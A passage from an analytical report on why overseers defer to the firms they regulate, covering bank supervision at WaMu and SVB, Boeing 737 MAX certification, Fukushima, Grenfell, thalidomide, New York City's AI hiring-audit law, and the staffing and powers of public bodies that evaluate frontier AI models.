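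Examiners also faced pressure from one another. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reports that colleagues mocked one examiner as "the housing 'bubble' boy" for his gloomy predictions about risky loans. Another examiner complained that people who criticised loans to borrowers with poor credit were called "chicken little". An examiner treated this way might keep quiet to protect his standing in the agency, whatever he thought of the bank's managers.

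John Reich, who headed the OTS from 2005 to 2009, told senators that a run by depositors, not a failure by regulators, had brought WaMu down. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* also reports that the agencies' inspectors general had echoed the Senate's criticism that week. A run could explain the timing of the failure, but not why the OTS had left known problems uncorrected for years.

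### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies, whose deposits were mostly uninsured. It invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced a loss on selling some of them, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve's review (2023), Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first but said supervisors had also failed to act forcefully enough.

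At first, SVB's supervisors lacked knowledge. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when a team of about eight supervised it. Its examiners generally came from pools that dealt with smaller banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. In May 2021 they rated its ability to meet withdrawals as "strong". One of their standard measures counted deposits as stable unless they were large fixed-term deposits or came through brokers. SVB therefore scored well, even though its deposits were concentrated in large uninsured accounts that customers could empty in a day.

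A new team of about 20 took over in 2021 and by November had identified six weaknesses in the bank's management of this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how the team then considered a downgrade. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory in July, and staff doubted whether changing the rating so soon was reasonable. Board staff in Washington let the team delay its first ratings until August 2022. Supervisors took more than seven months to prepare an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

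By then supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but weren't sure their superiors would support them. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Investigators may find no order to drop an action when staff drop it themselves because they expect a refusal.

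The Board's checks on its regional supervisors did not catch the problem either. It rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision programmes "strong" or "effective" every year from 2018 to 2022. Some of the Board staff who evaluated these programmes also helped decide large banks' ratings, so they were partly evaluating their own decisions.

The Federal Reserve was investigating itself, and some of the policies it criticised dated from Barr's predecessor. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers worked with hindsight and had less than seven weeks. They also admitted the root cause of the delays was "difficult to ascertain".

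In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic of the review argued that examiners had looked at the wrong things and that simply making them tougher would not help. The review's list of problems partly supports this. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Only seven were specifically about interest rates or meeting withdrawals, while at least 13 were about computer systems, data or cybersecurity.

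Examiners who simply believed whatever the bank told them would be unlikely to make that many findings. However, it is easier for an examiner to record a problem than to force a bank to fix it. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's risks while the bank was in the programme for smaller banks, and recommended training for examiners in that programme. Training would have helped more with the early mistakes than with the later delays.

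### Cultural capture, caution and orders from above

The law professor James Kwak (2014) offers a different explanation in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position when it comes from people they see as like themselves (identity), look up to (status) or know (relationships). This cultural capture requires no bribe or job offer, and regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

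A culturally captured examiner, a cautious one and one who is following orders might all send the bank the same mild letter. But other evidence could tell them apart:

- If orders from above are the cause, examiners' drafts should be harsher than the final letters, and the gap should change when the leadership does.
- If examiners are culturally captured, the drafts themselves should be mild, especially for prestigious banks and for managers the examiners know well.
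- If they are merely cautious, they should want just as much proof before raising a bank's rating as before lowering it.

At Washington Mutual, the findings of Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examiners were much harsher than the agency's actions, so the explanation for its leniency must lie mainly with the examiners' superiors. They may have been culturally captured: National Mortgage News' *WaMu Policing Slammed in Senate Hearing* reports Senator Carl Levin's charge that the OTS saw the bank as a "constituent". But the agency's dependence on fees could have produced the same attitude.

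Kwak's account fits parts of the New York Fed record better. Beim attributed some of the deference there to people's natural wish to stay on good terms with those they see every day. In Segarra's recordings, a Fed lawyer praised Goldman's "thoroughness" after a meeting that had left several questions unanswered. That praise might reflect the bank's status. Shared identity explains less of the record. Segarra had worked for three banks and interviewed at Goldman at least three times, yet she was tougher on Goldman than Silva, who had spent most of his career at the New York Fed.

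Silva may also have wanted to prevent a panic. He told his team that he had vomited during the 2008 crisis, when nobody knew how to stop the panic, and that he never wanted to come close to such a moment again. Segarra alleged that Silva feared Goldman would "explode" if customers learned that it had no proper conflict-of-interest policy. An official who softens a finding for this reason helps the bank, but may be trying to protect the public. State bank examiners, who gave higher ratings than federal ones, may have had a similar motive when local unemployment was high.

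Relationships can't explain much of the delay at SVB, because the new team had no long history with the bank and was still slow to downgrade it. Caution and pressure from above are more plausible explanations, but hard to separate. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, wondered whether supervisors had felt inhibited by their instructions. The blogger bankregblog, in *Assorted Thoughts on SVB*, called this explanation "frustratingly unfalsifiable", since outsiders can't easily tell a supervisor who felt held back from one who made a mistake.

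Staff gave a reason for dropping the agreement on information technology, which is better evidence than most, but they gave it after the bank had failed, when blaming policymakers was convenient. Drafts and emails written before the failure would be more reliable. Supervisors keep most of these documents confidential, so researchers inside the agencies are best placed to compare them with the final letters.

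### Banks that receive more attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied banks in general, not just those that had prompted an inquiry. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, they found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would predict. For example, a bank with $30 billion in assets would get more attention if it were the second largest in its district than if it were the twelfth largest.

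The researchers compared these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer. The most prominent bank in a district might also be more careful for reasons unrelated to supervisors. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that examiners generally do what banks want. If closer contact mainly made examiners more lenient, the banks they spent the most time on should not have been safer.

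Supervisors can reduce risk on average and still defer on particular points, which Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture. Extra supervisory hours would probably have helped at SVB while about eight people were trying to keep up with a bank that was tripling in size, but they would have helped less at Washington Mutual, where examiners had already written down what was wrong.

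## Inquiries into aviation, nuclear power and building safety

Unlike resident bank examiners, who work inside the firm but for the regulator, employees of American aircraft manufacturers do much of the regulator's checking. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner won most of its approvals before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

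The same questions apply to the MAX and the other cases here: what the overseer knew, whom it relied on, whether anyone inside objected, and who overruled them.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

American law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and approvals to qualified people in industry, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives". They were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. They also communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

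The FAA delegated more certification tasks to Boeing as the 737 MAX neared approval, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers.

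The FAA had commissioned this panel, which included experts from nine other aviation authorities and from NASA. The panel pointed out that most authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the authority stays involved. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, so delegation gives the checking to people with little or no expertise gap. But the manufacturer pays them, and the agency's own engineers may stop learning the details. The panel thought the FAA's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had taken so little part in the work.

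The FAA meant to delegate the review of routine, low-risk designs and to review novel or safety-critical ones itself. To do this, it needs someone to tell it which designs are novel.

### What the FAA knew about the flight-control software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In both crashes, this sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

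Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and gave it more power to move the aircraft's tail surface. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never updated its safety assessment for this version, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. Boeing scattered its description of MCAS across several of the documents it sent the FAA, and the agency's staff could not have learned from them which sensors the system used or how far it could move the tail. The FAA received the hazard analysis only in summary, and too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the assumptions behind the analysis in its internal papers.

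The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and had to account for it in their flights, but their office did not tell the others. The office that oversaw Boeing and the office that set pilot training learned of the change only after the first crash. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing had asked the training office for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing that the system had become more powerful. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

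The committee also documented four cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives knew something important about the aircraft and apparently did not tell the FAA:

| Period | What representatives knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
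| 2015–2018 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had needed over 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result "catastrophic" | No specific rule required them to report it |
| 2016 | A test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly | A representative raised the problem inside Boeing, which made minor changes and found no real violation of a requirement |
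| 2017–2018 | A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, although the approved design included a working alert |

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, so the simulator result should have cast doubt on a central assumption of the design.

The FAA engineers who had never heard of the redesign were not deferring to Boeing about it. They were more like the judges in the debate experiments, who could not ask for a passage they didn't know existed. The FAA's decision to pass the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's representatives, after first keeping them for itself, is harder to classify. The FAA may have trusted Boeing too much, or it may have run short of engineers. The panel believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but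 nobody can now test that.

The representatives had the knowledge that the FAA lacked. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some did object. In 2015, one representative asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, as happened in both crashes, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. Boeing's procedures required representatives to try to settle such matters within the company first. An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

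The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, attributed the FAA's failures to "regulatory capture". Some of their evidence would help to meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Minutes from 2013 record Boeing's intention to avoid closer scrutiny of MCAS. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process, an FAA manager and a Boeing employee also jointly chaired the committee whose advice led the agency to expand its delegation programme. But elected legislators had asked for this cooperation, and hiding a design change from a regulator is closer to deception than to capture. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If it had, the rules were partly at fault, and a fully independent engineer would also have had to apply them.

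### Specialists whose managers sided with Boeing

The FAA's specialists did know about some other hazards, but their managers overruled them. The best-documented example is the lithium batteries on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787. G. Michael Collins, an FAA engineer for three decades, testified that a colleague proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container vented to the outside.

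The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports two more cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. One concerned lightning protection on the 787, and the other concerned the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from a failing engine might cut. Neither issue caused the MAX crashes. MCAS escaped scrutiny mainly because the specialists were uninformed, but in these cases they had the knowledge and, like the bank examiners at Washington Mutual, lacked their superiors' backing.

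In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft believed that external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to do so. But 71 percent said their immediate manager supported safety, so the respondents were not simply hostile to all their superiors.

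A manager may overrule a specialist for reasons other than deference to the firm. The specialist may see one hazard clearly, while the manager has to weigh it against other hazards and the cost of a fix. The fires are evidence that the battery engineer was right. To judge the lightning and rudder-cable decisions fairly, we would need to know what the managers knew and how they explained their decisions at the time.

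### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the regulator and the companies it regulated had reversed their proper roles. The electricity companies knew far more about their plants than the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency did, and used this advantage to delay or weaken its rules. The agency's officials often changed posts every few years, so they had little time to catch up. The agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

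In one example of this reversal, regulators in the early 1990s considered requiring plants to survive a long loss of electrical power, decided against it, and then asked the companies to help write the justification. This is a clear sign of deference, because regulators with sufficient reasons would not have needed the companies to supply them.

The regulator's ignorance doesn't fully explain its failures, however. According to the commission, the agency and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, yet gave no specific order to address it. The agency had also learned of emergency measures that American regulators introduced after the attacks of September 2001, but did not pass them on to Japanese companies. The commission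 thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

TEPCO knew more than the agency about how large a tsunami might be. In 2008 its engineers calculated that waves could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but the agency received this estimate only four days before the disaster. But in 2009 the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura, a member of one of the agency's expert panels, had already asked why TEPCO had not allowed for a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. TEPCO wanted more research first, and the agency let it wait.

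With more expertise, the agency would have been better able to challenge TEPCO's request for time. But it already knew enough in 2006 to demand watertight doors or backup power on higher ground. It may have failed to do so because it belonged to a ministry that wanted nuclear power to succeed or because it relied on the companies' cooperation. The commission condemned both, but its evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

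### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible panels added in a recent refurbishment. Several overseers should have kept such panels off a tall building, and each depended on another. The local council's inspectors relied on product certificates, the certifiers relied on laboratory tests, and the laboratory tested what manufacturers brought to it.

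The public inquiry's final report (2024) found failures at every stage. The council's building control department did not properly check that the new walls met the rules. The department had to compete for work with private inspectors, whom builders could choose and pay. The inquiry concluded that private inspectors' wish to keep customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition created a similar conflict for councils.

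The British Board of Agrément, a private body, had issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that the panels burned much more dangerously when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this danger. Arconic has denied selling an unsafe product. The inquiry also found the Board incompetent and too willing to accommodate the manufacturers who paid for its certificates.

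The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, was among the country's leading centres for fire testing, yet the Grenfell inquiry found that it sometimes put its standing with existing customers ahead of the integrity of its work. In 2014 it tested a wall containing insulation made by Celotex, whose products were also used at Grenfell. The wall passed with the help of fire-resisting boards at critical points, but the published description did not mention the boards. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme by Celotex in which the laboratory had been complicit.

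These findings fit the field experiment in Gujarat, where trained auditors reported false readings for the plants that hired them. The deception complicates the comparison, because part of the council inspector's mistake may have been warranted reliance on a certificate that appeared sound. The laboratory staff did not have that excuse, because they could see the boards.

The government also failed, although it had no customers to please. In 2001 it paid for a large fire test of a wall with the same type of panel, which burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The inquiry attributed much of the department's later inaction to a drive to reduce regulation, which led officials to ignore or delay even matters of life and death. The inaction helped the manufacturers, but nobody had to pay or outwit officials to cause it.

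### A refusal: thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before, and she never approved it. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children around the world but only a small number in the United States, mostly through samples Merrell had given to doctors for what it called trials.

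Kelsey did not know about the birth defects, and there is no sign that Merrell did either, but she could see that the evidence of safety was poor. A chemist and a pharmacologist who reviewed the application with her also found faults in it. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal reporting nerve damage in long-term users of the drug, and demanded more data. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. She had reason to ask, because during the war she had worked on quinine and found that rabbit embryos could not break it down as adult rabbits did.

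Her expertise therefore worked as the models of verifiable evidence require. Merrell knew more about its drug, but she knew which tests were missing and treated their absence as a reason to refuse. An FAA engineer could have done the same with MCAS by asking what would happen if the sensor failed, but only after learning that the redesigned system depended on one sensor.

Since 1938 the law had required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, so Kelsey didn't have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. But if the agency failed to object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey avoided this by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

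Merrell contacted Kelsey or her superiors about 50 times and complained that she was being unreasonable, but her superiors supported her. If they had behaved like the managers in the 787 battery case, she would have written a critical memo and the drug would still have been approved. She also had a secure government job and didn't need Merrell's goodwill. Because she had all these advantages at once, we can't tell from this case which of them was indispensable. We can say only that, under the 60-day rule, an equally expert reviewer without her persistence or her superiors' support would have failed to block the drug.

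### The trouble with studying disasters

Governments order inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries can't show how often overseers defer or how often deference does no harm. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 designs and defers to the firm on 300 of them. Disaster follows 2 percent of those 300 approvals and 1 percent of the other 700. Inquiries into the 13 disasters will find that the regulator deferred in 6 cases. A reader of all 13 reports would not learn that the regulator had deferred 300 times, or that 294 of those approvals led to no disaster.

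Finding deference before a disaster does not prove that it raised the risk. If regulators deferred in 300 of 1,000 approvals, and 1 percent of approvals ended in disaster whether or not the regulator deferred, there would be 10 disasters, and inquiries would find deference in 3 of them. To tell whether deference raises the risk, researchers need to know how common it is among approvals that nobody investigates.

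In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident. Delegated certification evidently did not make flying dangerous in general. But this record makes the programme look better than it was, because it leaves out the two MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines, and because many of the aircraft in service had been certified before the FAA gave Boeing control of its representatives.

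Hindsight adds to the problem. The committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and anyone reading them after the crashes would notice a 2015 question about sensor failure. But engineers on a large project raise many concerns that come to nothing, and nobody examines the records of a safe aircraft as closely. Documents written before a disaster can therefore show how a warning got lost, but not how unusual that was.

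The thalidomide case is also selected for its outcome. Kelsey became famous because the drug turned out to be terrible. A reviewer who delayed a safe and useful drug for equally good reasons would probably be forgotten, and the patients who went without it would be hard to identify. A regulator could judge its decisions more fairly by having outsiders examine a random sample of them, including refusals and approvals that turned out well, as closely as inquiries examine disasters.

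### Reforms up to 2026

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how the agency appointed an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to judge Boeing's repair of MCAS, rather than relying on its ordinary process. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that restored the FAA's say over who could act as a representative at Boeing. The law also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, limited the delegation of critical new design features and prohibited interference with representatives' work.

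These changes reduced the representatives' dependence on Boeing but did not end it. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing had reorganised the programme in ways that made retaliation against them harder. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first. In January 2024 a fuselage panel had blown off a MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault, and the FAA responded by limiting production and sending in more inspectors.

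In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining banks in a similar way. If the FAA published how many defects each side found, researchers could check whether Boeing's staff were more lenient.

Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which doesn't belong to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its officials are in principle barred from returning to jobs promoting the industry. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical support organisation to strengthen its expertise. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the standards introduced after Fukushima,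 and, as in Kelsey's case, the company bore the burden of proof.

Britain's Building Safety Act of 2022 ended developers' freedom to choose who checks the tallest residential buildings in England and gave the job to a new Building Safety Regulator. Private inspectors still compete for work on other buildings. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and the government agreed to set one up.

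In January 2026 the government moved the new regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety agency, and made it a separate body. By then the regulator was notorious for delays. Approvals for new buildings that should have taken 12 weeks often took far longer, partly because it could not find enough qualified engineers and inspectors. Developers could no longer choose a lenient inspector, but the regulator still had to compete with them to hire people who understood the buildings.

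## Public bodies that enforce AI law

Like Britain's new building regulator, the agency that enforces New York City's law on AI hiring software is short of experts. Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to make up for this.

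The law, known as Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must tell candidates about it, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and post a summary of the results on the employer's website. The auditor therefore judges the software, while the department judges whether employers have obeyed the law. Researchers have studied the auditors' work, and state officials have checked the department's.

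### What a bias audit calculates

An auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

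American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on which applicants the auditor counts. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The calculation also excludes applicants whose sex or race is unknown, although the summary must include their number.

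Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 52 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 50 were men, women would have the higher selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that missing data of this kind could often bring a tool's ratio below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule.

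For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers may use the scores differently. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, a disparity an auditor could miss while following the city's formula exactly.

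### Employers that posted no audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their software. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and two other criteria 30 percent each must commission an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score 30 percent and an interview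 40 percent does not have to. Outsiders can't see these weights. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where the absence of an audit can't be interpreted. An employer without an audit may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad result.

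Models of verifiable evidence, in which an overseer counts a firm's silence against it, help explain why so little was disclosed. That inference works only if the overseer knows the firm has a result to disclose, and in New York a silent employer with a biased tool looks the same as an employer with no tool. If every employer had to declare its hiring software in a public register, silence about an audit would be much more informative.

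Publishing can also be riskier for an employer than breaking the law. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a low published ratio could be used against the employer in a discrimination suit. If such a suit would cost $5 million and publishing makes one 20 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of publishing is $1 million, nearly twice the maximum annual penalty.

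The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. They cite interviews by Groves and colleagues (2024) in which people in the audit business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People who sell audits have some interest in saying that bias is common, but their account of unpublished audits fits what Wright and colleagues saw. One employer had taken down an audit that reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the software.

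### What auditors need from their clients

The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the same arrangement led to false readings in Gujarat. The bias auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed talked more about access to data than about this arrangement. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, which holds much of the data the auditor needs but has no duty under the law. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Others faced confidentiality agreements, or clients who handed over very little at first.

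The city's rules also leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must largely work out for themselves how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance barely covered sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could pick the rows of data that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed a fifty-fifty split because that was roughly the national figure.

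The Gujarat reform would not remove this dependence on data. An auditor whom the regulator assigns to a factory can put her own probe in the chimney, but a bias auditor can't collect her own data on applicants. Even if the city picked the auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, they would still have to use whatever records the employer and vendor supplied. A legal duty to hand over complete records would address this problem better than changing who pays the auditors.

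The law requires auditors to be independent but doesn't require any qualification or licence. The auditors interviewed had backgrounds in statistics, software, human resources and psychology. Many worked for companies they already knew, and some also sold advice on data or on using AI responsibly. Two interviewees said this advisory work paid better than the audits. An auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason to keep it happy. But another interviewee said she needed to work closely with clients on their data to audit them well, so a strict ban on advice might make audits more independent but leave auditors with worse data.

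### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on how the department had enforced the law over its first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

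This comparison resembles a backcheck, and it is unusually useful for judging the role of expertise because the two reviews covered the same published audits. The department therefore can't blame employers for hiding what the Comptroller found. However, the 17 violations are only potential ones, and the Comptroller's staff may have been quick to count doubtful cases because they were looking for failures in the department's work. Even if only half of the 17 are real violations, the department missed nearly all of those.

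Lack of expertise is part of the explanation, but the department had more help available than it used. Mayuga testified that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had advised on the rules. The Comptroller found that the department did not consult that office or use its own enforcement workbook when it judged whether employers had complied. Neither account of the Comptroller's findings mentions job offers, industry money or pressure from employers. The department's mistakes look more like a failure to notice problems than deference. A reviewer who doesn't know what a proper bias audit contains finds nothing to object to and passes the audit by default, as poorly trained state bank examiners may have done.

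The department also chose to mostly wait for complaints, which made this worse. Mayuga told the council that it had received few. But when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants can also hardly complain about software they don't know exists, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence of how many employers break the law.

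All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the department was checking only employers that had at least tried to comply. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including making more use of the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

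### Bodies that face frontier developers

A city official can review a bias audit with some knowledge of statistics, but judging the safety of a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes skills that few people outside the companies building such models have. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain, and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. Frontier AI meets all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, and estimate that the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff to do so.

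Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't assess how well it works. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own staff carried out most of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX. They also say the estimate of hundreds of staff is a rough first attempt.

Of the main government bodies in this field, the European Commission's AI Office has the firmest legal basis. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, either directly or through experts it appoints. It can also fine a developer that refuses access. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but not all of them supervise developers. The office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. Japan separated promotion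 from supervision for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has more technical expertise but less legal power. It had about 100 technical staff in 2025, some of them from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2024 to lead its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No law requires developers to give the institute their models, so it relies on companies agreeing to testing.

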